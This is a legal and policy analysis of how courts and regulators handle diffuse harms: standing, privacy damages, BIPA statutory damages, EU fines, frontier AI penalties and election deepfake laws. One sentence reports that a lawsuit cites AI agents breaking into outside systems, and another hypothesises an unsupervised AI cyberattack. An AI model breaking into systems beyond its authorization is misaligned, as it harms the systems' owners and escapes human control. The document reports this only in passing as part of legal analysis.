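Anyone who sues in a US federal court must have standing, a requirement that the Supreme Court derives from Article III of the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) lists three conditions: the person has a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is imminent, the defendant probably caused it, and a court could probably remedy it. Congress cannot waive any of these conditions.

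The size of an injury hardly affects whether someone has standing to sue. The Supreme Court said in 2017 that losing even a small amount of money is ordinarily an injury, so every customer in the overcharging example would have standing. Standing is harder to determine when the loss is neither financial nor physical.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a people-search website that had published false information about his education, family, wealth and age. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people sue over certain violations without proving that they lost anything. The Supreme Court ruled that a "bare procedural violation" of such a law is not enough to give someone standing to sue, because some errors, such as a wrong zip code, may hurt nobody. An intangible harm can count if it closely resembles one for which English or American courts have traditionally allowed lawsuits.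 The justices sent the case back, and an appeals court decided in 2017 that Robins had standing.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) showed how many people this rule can exclude. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked people as potential matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because their first and last names matched names on the list. Sergio Ramirez, whom a car dealer had turned away after seeing the alert, sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages over the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to potential creditors, which resembled the traditional harm of defamation. The other 6,332 had no standing because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files during the period at issue.

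The vote was 5–4. Justice Clarence Thomas, who usually takes conservative positions, wrote the main dissent, arguing that violating a person's own legal right should be enough. Howe (2021) reports in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that Justice Elena Kagan still wanted a concrete injury but expected her approach to produce the same result as Thomas's in nearly every case. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Article III Standing* that the two rulings cast serious doubt on Congress's power to create rights that people can enforce in federal court.

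Lower courts have found it hard to decide which harms are concrete. According to the Congressional Research Service, one appeals court decided that printing ten digits of a customer's credit card number on a receipt was not a concrete harm, and another decided that printing all 16 was.

### State courts and attorneys general

Article III's standing requirement applies only in federal courts, so a person who lacks standing there may still be able to sue in state court. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

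This difference can lead each side to argue against its usual interest. When Illinois residents sued the facial-recognition company Clearview AI in state court, they deliberately claimed no injury beyond the violation itself. Clearview wanted the case in federal court, so it argued that its practices had concretely injured them. In 2021 a federal appeals court disagreed and let the case return to state court.

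Some states are stricter than Illinois about who can sue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the state's attorney general can sue without finding an injured customer. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle the state's claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data, and Texas never had to prove what each resident had lost. Attorneys general face other limits, such as their budgets, statutory powers and politics.

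Standing would not prevent a legislature from adding diffuse harms to the definition of catastrophic risk, because attorneys general enforce all three state frontier AI laws. It would not be much of an obstacle under Anthropic's draft federal bill either, because the Commerce Department would bring the case and the federal government can sue to enforce its own laws. Standing would matter mainly if lawmakers also wanted to let victims sue.

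### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair" business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. Under an FTC policy statement (1980), a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote these tests into law in 1994.

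A footnote in the statement says that an injury may be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people". The FTC used this idea against the pest-control company Orkin, which had raised annual fees for about 207,000 customers despite promising never to do so. The increases brought in more than $7 million over four years, or about $34 per customer. An appeals court upheld the FTC's decision in 1988.

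An AI system that overcharged 60 million people could meet the first test just as easily. But the statement excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", and the FTC said that emotional effects would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Many privacy harms, and most of the frustration people feel with automated decisions, would therefore be hard to bring under the test.

Relying on the FTC has other drawbacks. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting refunds in federal court, although slower routes remain. The FTC's priorities also change with its leadership. In 2024 it accused Rytr of an unfair practice for offering an AI tool that could write unlimited customer reviews from very little information. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside its order against Rytr, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order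 burdened AI innovation.

### Compensation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress or loss of control over personal data. The leading case began when Austria's postal service used an algorithm to infer people's political preferences. One man was upset to learn that the algorithm had linked him to a particular party, and he asked for 1,000 euros. The postal service had not shared the inference with anyone, so under *TransUnion* he would have been in a similar position to the 6,332 people who could not sue.

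The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that national courts may not require damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness before awarding compensation. The claimant still had to prove that the violation had caused him damage. In later cases the court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse after a data leak can count as damage, but not a purely hypothetical risk.

*Bindl v Commission* (2025) shows how small a successful claim can be. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025), Thomas Bindl chose to sign in with Facebook when he registered for an event on a European Commission website. This sent his IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to Meta in the United States without the required safeguards. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, found that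 the transfer left him in "a position of some uncertainty" about how his data would be used, and awarded him the 400 euros he had asked for. It rejected his claims over data sent through Amazon's network and his request for another 800 euros over access to information.

The court decided the case under a separate regulation for EU institutions. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the court's reasoning can partly apply to the GDPR. If it does, the same award to a million website visitors would cost 400 million euros. National courts may well award less. In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about 100 euros might be appropriate for people who lost control of their data when outsiders copied it from Facebook. That leak affected about six million people in Germany, so even awards of 100 euros could total 600 million euros.

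Few people would go to court for 100 euros, but EU countries must now let approved organizations, such as consumer groups, sue on behalf of many people. The AI Act extended these collective actions to violations of the Act. Each country decides whether people have to sign up or are included automatically unless they object, which greatly affects how many take part.

An approved group that sues only to stop a practice does not need to show that any individual suffered a loss. In May 2025, a German consumer organization asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of its adult users. The court refused because it considered the training lawful on a preliminary review, not because the harm to each user was too small.

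### *Lloyd v Google*

Britain's Supreme Court took a stricter view of mass claims in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Google had secretly tracked iPhone users through the Safari browser in 2011 and 2012. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million of them and suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. To avoid examining millions of individual cases, Lloyd argued that everyone had suffered the same harm by losing control of their data.

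The court unanimously rejected the claim. The data protection law in force at the time required each person to prove financial loss or distress, and the court could not calculate compensation without knowing how Google had used each person's data. It accepted that Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law, after which individuals could seek compensation separately. But that ruling would have brought in no money, so investors had no reason to fund that stage.

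The Court of Appeal found the same difficulty in a case about 1.6 million patients whose hospital records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind. It dismissed the case in December 2024 because the patients' circumstances differed too much for one person to represent them all. In August 2025 the same court ruled that claims under Britain's current data protection law have no minimum threshold of seriousness. A person in Britain can therefore sue over a small harm but will still struggle to sue on behalf of millions of others, and an individual claim is of little use when a lawyer costs more than the likely award.

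### The argument over privacy harms

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue that the law should recognize small harms spread across many people. They divide privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, relationship, discrimination and autonomy harms. Autonomy harms include manipulation and the loss of control over one's data. American courts often dismiss privacy harms because each one looks minor, but Citron and Solove point out that a person may suffer hundreds of them from different companies. They propose that courts require proof of harm when a lawsuit is meant to compensate victims, but not when it is meant to deter companies from breaking the law.

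Business groups reply that adding up trivial complaints produces enormous bills for little benefit. In *TransUnion and Concrete Harm*, a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, Pincus, Parasharami and colleagues (2022) link what they call "no-injury" lawsuits to laws that set a fixed sum for each violation, which a class action multiplies by the number of members. The jury in the TransUnion case awarded $60 million, which courts reduced to $40 million before the Supreme Court overturned it, according to JD Supra. The original award was about $7,300 per person, although most of the class could not show that anyone outside the company had seen the false alert.

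Victims often receive very little. A 2019 FTC staff study of consumer class actions found that in the median case, 9% of people who received notice filed a claim. The average was 4% when larger cases were given more weight. Clearview AI could not afford to pay the people whose faces it had collected. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that instead gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million, so their compensation depends on how well the company does.

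Low claim rates are a good reason to doubt that these suits compensate people. They are weaker evidence against deterrence, because a company that pays $50 million and does not get the unclaimed money back has the same reason to change its behavior whether the money reaches 4% of its victims or all of them. The Clearview settlement is better evidence for the business groups, since a bill that a company cannot pay may deter others but leaves little for the victims.

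Large verdicts do not always ruin a company, either. In September 2025 a federal jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data from 98 million users who had turned off a tracking setting. That is a little over $4 per person, which hardly helps the victims. It is also about 11 hours of 2024 revenue for Google's parent company, so it may not worry the company much.

### What this means for AI cases

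Federal courts readily hear AI cases about money. In November 2026 a magistrate judge in California narrowed a proposed class action over how Anthropic advertised the usage limits of its more expensive Claude subscriptions, but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading" (Law360, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). Subscribers to the AI search company Perplexity filed a similar proposed class action, claiming it sharply cut its service mid-contract (Law360, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). Subscribers in both cases could have lost only modest sums, but they can show that they paid.

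Privacy cases depend more on comparisons with older law. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let callers pursue a claim that Google's AI software had eavesdropped on their customer-service calls to companies such as Verizon. Older law already treats eavesdropping as a wrong. Six months later, the appeals court that covers California ruled that a shopper had no standing to sue over Microsoft software that recorded her movements on a pet-supply website. The judges compared the software to a store clerk who watches which aisles are popular.

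The table applies these rules to four harms, assuming that the other conditions of each law are met.

| Harm | Private suit in US federal court | FTC unfairness case | Compensation under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI overcharges 60 million people by $20 each | Yes, because $20 is a concrete loss | Yes, because the total is large | Only if the company misused personal data |
| AI wrongly marks 8,000 people as fraudsters in files that no outsider sees | Probably not | Possibly, if the marks create a significant risk of concrete harm | Yes, for people who can prove distress or other damage |
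| A political slant in an AI assistant slightly shifts millions of voters' opinions | Probably not | Probably not, because they lose no money | Only if the assistant misused personal data |
| Voters stop believing genuine recordings | No | No | No |

### Harm to the public as a whole

Each overcharged customer lost a separate $20, so a court can add up the losses one customer at a time. It can't add up voters' loss of trust in recordings this way, because no voter has a separate share of the damage.

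Federal courts call a complaint that everyone shares equally a "generalized grievance". The Supreme Court held in 1992 that citizens cannot sue merely because they want the government to obey the law, since protecting the public interest is mainly a job for Congress and the president. In *TransUnion*, the majority applied a similar limit to suits against companies, saying that Congress may not let people without concrete harm sue "simply to enforce general compliance with regulatory law" (quoted in Public Citizen's *Supreme Court Limits FCRA Standing in TransUnion v. Ramirez*). Even Justice Thomas, who would let people sue over violations of their own rights without further harm, wrote in *Spokeo* that someone suing over a duty owed to the whole community must show individual damage (LexPlug's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins*).

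In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin voters could challenge a biased electoral map only for its effect on their own districts, not on the whole state. But in January 2026 the court let a congressman challenge how Illinois counted late-arriving ballots, because candidates have a personal interest in how officials count the votes. A candidate defamed by an AI-generated fake could likewise sue over the damage to their own reputation, but the court would not assess the damage to the election.

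A widely shared harm can still support a lawsuit if each person experiences it concretely. In 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue for information about a political group's donors that they believed the law entitled them to see. Congress could similarly give voters a right to see the results of developers' tests for election manipulation. After *TransUnion*, a voter refused those results would probably have to show that not having them had a real consequence, such as making it harder to judge a campaign message.

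Regulators have more freedom than private plaintiffs, but they still need a law that covers the harm. The FTC's authority over unfair practices protects people as consumers but not as voters. In the 1970s the agency tried to use this authority against practices it thought violated public policy. According to a 2003 speech by an FTC official, this alarmed Congress and led to the narrower test in force today.

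A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 will test whether private groups can sue over a danger to everyone. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites AI agents that broke into outside systems and the companies' own warnings about human extinction. Two months earlier, AI users had sued four of the same companies, claiming that a public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally slowed development (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

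The users' claim is more conventional, because customers can say that weaker competition made them pay more or get a worse product. The nonprofits allege a far greater danger, but they must also have lost money or property of their own. California's highest court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organization can qualify if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024 for groups that spend money opposing a policy, so the nonprofits would have a harder time in federal court.

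A state attorney general could avoid this problem by suing for public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as the use of a road. States have used this claim against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results, and judges might not extend it to trust in elections. A frontier AI law could instead require developers to assess specified harms to elections or courts and let the attorney general penalize companies that fail to do so. The attorney general would then have to prove only that a company skipped the assessment, not that any voter suffered a loss.

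## Fixed damages and revenue-based fines as measures of rights harms

When a court penalizes a company for skipping a required assessment, it has no loss on which to base the penalty. But the law already sets amounts of money for many rights violations without proof of loss. Statutory damages are a fixed sum that a company owes for each violation or each victim. The law caps turnover-based fines at a percentage of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so the maximum fine depends on the company's size. Because both express a rights violation as an amount of money, a legislature might try to compare that amount with the $1 billion property threshold in the frontier AI laws.

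### The price of a fingerprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a person's fingerprint, face scan or similar data. Its section on damages, *740 ILCS 14/20*, lets a victim recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if it is larger. A court can also make the company pay the victim's legal fees.

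These sums make it worthwhile to sue over a violation that may have cost the victim nothing. They are not estimates of the loss from an unauthorized scan. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that victims can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The case concerned a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint, which an amusement park company had taken for a season pass.

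### One violation per scan or per person

The hamburger chain White Castle had its workers scan a finger to use a computer or see a pay stub. Latrina Cothron, a manager, sued because the company had not gotten the required consent. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that each scan and each transmission of the data to an outside company was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion if Cothron sued on behalf of 9,500 current and former workers, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*.

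White Castle's total would have been $9.5 million if each worker had counted once, at $1,000. Counting each scan separately made the total about 1,800 times as large, although the conduct and the workers affected were the same. The company later settled for about $9.4 million.

The table compares the two ways of counting in three large cases.

| Company | One violation per person | Counting repeated violations | Settlement |
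|---|---|---|---|
| White Castle, 9,500 workers | $9.5 million at $1,000 each | More than $17 billion | About $9.4 million |
| BNSF, 45,600 truck drivers | $228 million at $5,000 each | $684 million | $75 million |
| Facebook, about 6.9 million users | $6.9 billion at $1,000 each | Unknown | $650 million |

The railroad BNSF collected drivers' fingerprints at its rail yards. In 2022, a jury found one reckless or intentional violation per driver, which produced the $228 million award. After the White Castle ruling, the drivers asked the judge to count three violations per driver instead, or 136,800 in total. The judge threw out the original award so that a jury could decide the amount, and BNSF then settled. Facebook's case concerned software that recognized faces in users' photos. The company settled for about $94 per class member, less than a tenth of the lower statutory sum. Google paid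 $100 million over a similar feature in Google Photos.

Claims Journal (2023) reports that the majority in the White Castle case responded to the $17 billion figure by treating damages as discretionary, so that juries could keep awards from becoming astronomical. Justice David Overstreet objected that the court had given juries and judges no standard for doing so. His dissent appears in the Washington Legal Foundation's *Latrina Cothron, Appellee, v. White Castle System, Inc., Appellant* (2023), a digest from a group that opposes much business litigation. He calculated that Cothron alone could claim more than $7 million for about 1,500 scans over five years. He also cited a report that biometric cases in Illinois courts had risen 65% in the two months after the ruling.

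The legislature changed the counting rule in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the victim gets "at most, one recovery". This is slightly more generous to victims than per-person counting, which is what people often call it. Sharing the data is a separate violation for each recipient. On a plain reading, an employer that scanned a worker's face and finger and sent both scans to three vendors could still owe that worker eight awards.

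In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new rule to lawsuits already under way when it took effect, as the privacy lawyer Libbie Canter explains. The court also read "at most" to mean a victim might get less than one full award, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. The federal court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would interpret a state law, so the Illinois court could still disagree.

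### When the total becomes unconstitutional

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits statutory damages only loosely. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 award against a railroad that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, more than 100 times the loss. The court said an award is unconstitutional if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". It considered the public's interest in fair prices and how often a railroad could repeat the offense, as well as the passenger's loss. That reasoning suits harms that are small for each victim but affect millions of people.

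The harder cases involve an award that is reasonable for one person but enormous when a court multiplies it across many violations. A federal law sets damages of $500 for an illegal automated phone call. When a company made about 3.2 million such calls to promote a film, the total came to $1.6 billion. The trial judge cut it to $10 per call, or $32 million, and an appeals court upheld the cut in 2019. In 2022, another appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award for about 1.85 million calls, because the total might be excessive even though $500 per call was lawful.

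Justice Overstreet thought the White Castle figure might fail this test. He cited business groups that had reviewed more than 1,700 cases filed since 2019 and found no plaintiff who alleged a data breach or identity theft. This is good evidence that the $17 billion figure had little to do with any harm the workers had suffered, but weaker evidence that the privacy law was unnecessary, because the consent rule is meant to prevent leaks and people can't replace stolen fingerprints.

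### Fines that grow with the company

European regulators choose a fine up to a ceiling based on the company's revenue, rather than multiplying a fixed sum by the number of victims. For the most serious violations of the GDPR, the ceiling is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Under the Digital Services Act, the ceiling is 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

The AI Act sets several ceilings on fines. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces the limits for banned uses of AI, up to 7% of revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher, and for many other violations, up to 3% or €15 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same 3% and €15 million limits for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, along with the power to restrict models that pose significant risks, according to Benzinga's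 *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026). There is no track record yet to show how large those fines will be.

Regulators have usually stayed far below the ceilings of the older laws. Ireland's data protection authority imposed the best-known GDPR fine, €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. This was about 1% of Meta's revenue. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 over its database of faces. Later that year Italy's authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT's use of personal data. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period and that it would appeal.

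In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging the social media platform X €120 million, partly for "deceptive design practices" in its blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in the EU's General Court and that the US Justice Department has asked to support the challenge. In July 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit products, the largest fine under the Act at that point, according to Corder (2026). Alibaba, which owns AliExpress, had revenue of €122 billion in 2025 (Startmag, *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine*). If Alibaba's revenue is the right base, the fine was about 0.45% of it, and the 6% ceiling would have allowed €7.3 billion.

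Officials stress that the ceiling is "a maximum, not a target", according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the fine must be proportionate to the violation's nature, gravity, recurrence and duration. The fine therefore partly reflects the harm, up to a ceiling that depends only on the company's size.

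Some of these fines punish poor risk management. The European Commission fined the retailer Temu €200 million in May 2026 for not properly assessing the risk of illegal products on its site. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission did not have to put a value on the injuries the products had caused.

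A duty to assess risks does not guarantee that a company reduces them. In December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated versions of public figures. The risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission is also investigating X over its AI chatbot, Grok, which let users make sexualized images of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. She argues that regulators who cannot enforce the law in this case are unlikely to enforce it against more contested kinds of content.

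### Penalties in the frontier laws

The penalties in the American state laws are very small by comparison. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 had penalties ten times as high.

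The table applies each rule to two imaginary developers, one just above the state laws' revenue threshold and one much larger. It assumes that each law covers the conduct.

| Law | Penalty | Developer with $600 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act and Illinois act, repeat violation | Up to $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
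| S. 2938, violation lasting 30 days | At least $1 million a day | At least $30 million | At least $30 million |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3% of revenue | $18 million | $1.5 billion |
| GDPR, most serious violations | Up to 4% | $24 million | $2 billion |
| Digital Services Act | Up to 6% | $36 million | $3 billion |
| AI Act, banned practices | Up to 7% | $42 million | $3.5 billion |

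The larger developer earns $1 million in about ten minutes, so SB 53's maximum fine could cost it less than the staff time needed to comply. The total fine also depends on how a court counts violations, because SB 53 does not specify whether a safety framework that is missing for 200 days is one violation or 200.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, solves that problem with a daily penalty, and AGORA's copy sets no maximum. A developer that stayed out of the federal testing program for a year would owe at least $365 million. But the bill does not penalize a developer that joins the program and then releases a model that erodes civil liberties.

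In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends civil penalties that increase with repeated violations and with "global annual revenue", but it gives no percentage. At the AI Act's 3%, the larger developer could owe $1.5 billion for failing to conduct a required evaluation. The proposal would give developers a much stronger reason to comply than any of the state laws, but it would not make them assess more kinds of harm, because Anthropic wants to keep SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

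### Turning a price into a threshold

A court awards statutory damages after the fact, so it can get the list of workers from the company's records and find out whether they consented. A catastrophe threshold determines which dangers a developer must study and reduce before it releases a model, when there is no list of victims and perhaps no violation. If $1,000 per person is too much, a judge can lower the award or the parties can settle for less, but a threshold in the wrong place may lead developers to spend years on a trivial danger or never look at a grave one.

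If a legislature counted each violation of a person's biometric privacy as a $1,000 loss, a risk would meet the $1 billion property threshold and count as catastrophic once it could affect more than 1 million people. That result is consistent with Saeri and colleagues' scale, which rates a privacy breach affecting more than 1 million people as being as severe as a financial loss of $100 million to $10 billion. But other dollar values the law assigns to a privacy violation give very different thresholds.

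| Source of the price | Price per person | People needed to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's highest civil court, for lost control of Facebook data | About $114 (€100) | 8.8 million |
| The *Bindl* award | About $457 (€400) | 2.2 million |
| Illinois, negligent violation | $1,000 | 1 million |
| Illinois, intentional or reckless violation | $5,000 | 200,000 |
| White Castle's estimate under per-scan counting | About $1.8 million | About 560 |

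If the threshold had followed Illinois's rules for damages, collecting the fingerprints of about 560 workers over several years could have counted as a catastrophe in July 2024. Illinois changed the rules a month later, and it would then have taken 1 million people. The state made the change to protect businesses from ruinous lawsuits, not because of how much harm a scan does.

The conversion would also count mass violations that do little damage. If an AI photo app with 1.5 million users in Illinois had a consent form that left out how long the company keeps face scans, the omission would count as a $1.5 billion catastrophe at $1,000 per user, even if the company deleted every scan the next day. The 4,000 members of an Indigenous community who lose their public benefits would count for only $20 million at $5,000 each. Reaching the $1 billion threshold would take $250,000 per person.

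Most of the missing harms have no established dollar value. A legislature could value the harm of deceiving a voter at $1,000, but it would then take 1 million deceived voters to reach a $1 billion threshold in any election, even though the margin in Georgia's 2020 presidential race was under 12,000 votes. If the legislature set a higher value for close races, the developer would have to know before release which races will be close. The developer would also have to predict how many people a model might affect and whether a court would find a violation in each case.

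Due process would probably not stop a legislature from using such a formula, because the constitutional limit applies to what a company has to pay, and the formula would only trigger an assessment. The formula adds little, though, because $1 billion at $1,000 per person is 1 million people, and a legislature could write that number into the law directly, together with a test of how grave the harm must be. The formula's one real advantage is that it can combine different losses. If an unsupervised cyberattack destroyed $600 million of property and exposed 500,000 people's face scans, the total at $1,000 per person would be $1.1 billion, but the attack would meet neither a $1 billion property threshold nor a separate threshold of 1 million people.

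A revenue-based fine would make an even worse threshold. If fines were capped at 3% of revenue and a violation counted as catastrophic whenever the maximum fine exceeded $1 billion, the classification would depend only on whether the company had more than about $33 billion in revenue. Revenue is a much better basis for penalizing developers that skip an assessment. A state could list the rights harms that developers must assess and cap the penalty for failing to assess them at 0.1% of worldwide revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would then face a penalty of up to $50 million, fifty times SB 53's maximum, and the state would not have to assign a dollar value to anyone's rights.

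## What the First Amendment allows in the United States

A state can fine a developer for skipping an assessment only if the Constitution lets the state require it. That power is rarely in doubt when the assessment covers leaks of face scans, because nobody has a free-speech right to steal data. Manipulation and misinformation are harder to regulate because they are usually speech, which the First Amendment protects from both federal and state governments. Since 2024, federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Legislatures can still punish some lies, especially lies about how to vote, and can probably require developers to disclose some facts about their models.

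### Which lies the government may punish

A law is "content-based" if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on false statements about candidates is content-based, but a limit on noise after midnight is not. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. The government must then prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary, which it usually fails to do.

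The First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a member of a California water board who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was then a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, although the six justices did not agree on how strict the test for such laws should be. A year later, Congress passed a narrower law that punishes such lies only when the liar seeks money or another tangible benefit.

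The government may punish a few kinds of false speech, each with its own conditions.

| False speech | What the government or victim usually has to show | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A deliberate lie told to get money or something else of value | A cloned voice of a candidate asks for donations to a fake campaign |
| Defamation | Damage to someone's reputation; a public figure must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth | A fake recording of a senator taking a bribe |
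| Impersonating an official | A false claim to act with government authority | A chatbot poses as the county election office |
| False voting information | A deliberate lie about when, where or how to vote | A robocall gives the wrong election date |

The last of these is the most useful for elections but the least settled. In a 2018 footnote that was not part of its ruling, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey over fake 2016 advertisements telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy, so the court did not settle the free-speech question.

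None of these exceptions covers a lie about what a tax bill would do, however many people believe it. Appeals courts struck down a Minnesota law against false claims about ballot questions in 2014 and an Ohio law against false statements about candidates in 2016. In 2023 another appeals court ruled against a North Carolina law on false "derogatory reports" about candidates. Such laws can be misused. Under Ohio's, a candidate could file a complaint shortly before an election and make an opponent spend the last days of the campaign answering it.

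### The election deepfake cases

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video in which an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris says she is "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it a parody. Governor Newsom denounced the video and signed two deepfake bills in September, and Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

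One of the bills, AB 2839, banned digitally altered media that looked authentic and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025). He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections. But the law went well beyond defamation and fraud, because it required no actual harm and let anyone who received a banned video sue. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one.

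AB 2839 allowed parodies that carried a label, but the required lettering was so large that the label could fill the screen. Judge Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video broke it.

The judge suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or only provable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting. Or it could limit enforcement to lawsuits by candidates whom the speech had harmed.

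The other bill, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block deceptive election content. Judge Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. He did not rule on the First Amendment claims (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). Section 230 may not protect AI developers in the same way, because it covers content that someone else provides, and a model generates its own.

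Hawaii's law failed for similar reasons. It criminalized recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters". In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck it down in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, finding that the state had neither used the least restrictive means nor shown that existing laws were inadequate. She agreed that the state's interest was compelling, but noted that nothing in the record showed whether the legislature had considered examples of deepfakes that had affected an election.

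| Law | Ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Unconstitutional, August 2025 | Permanently blocked, but the order protects only the people and companies that sued |
| California AB 2655 | Conflicts with Section 230, August 2025 | On appeal; the order protects only X and Rumble |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Unconstitutional, January 2026 | Permanently blocked by the trial court |
| Montana's law on AI campaign ads | Free-speech objections accepted, September 2026 | The state cannot enforce it against one political committee and a former legislator |
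| Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law | No ruling yet on whether it is constitutional | In force |

*Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the Montana plaintiffs feared prosecution because of complaints and official action during the primary election.

Minnesota's deepfake law has survived for procedural reasons. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block it because one challenger, a state legislator, had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)), and the other, Kohls, lacked standing (Moreno's *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (2026)). X had failed to show standing in a separate case two months earlier. But the same appeals court struck down Minnesota's law on false ballot claims in 2014, and it would probably be skeptical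 of the deepfake law if someone with standing challenged it.

### Whose speech a model produces

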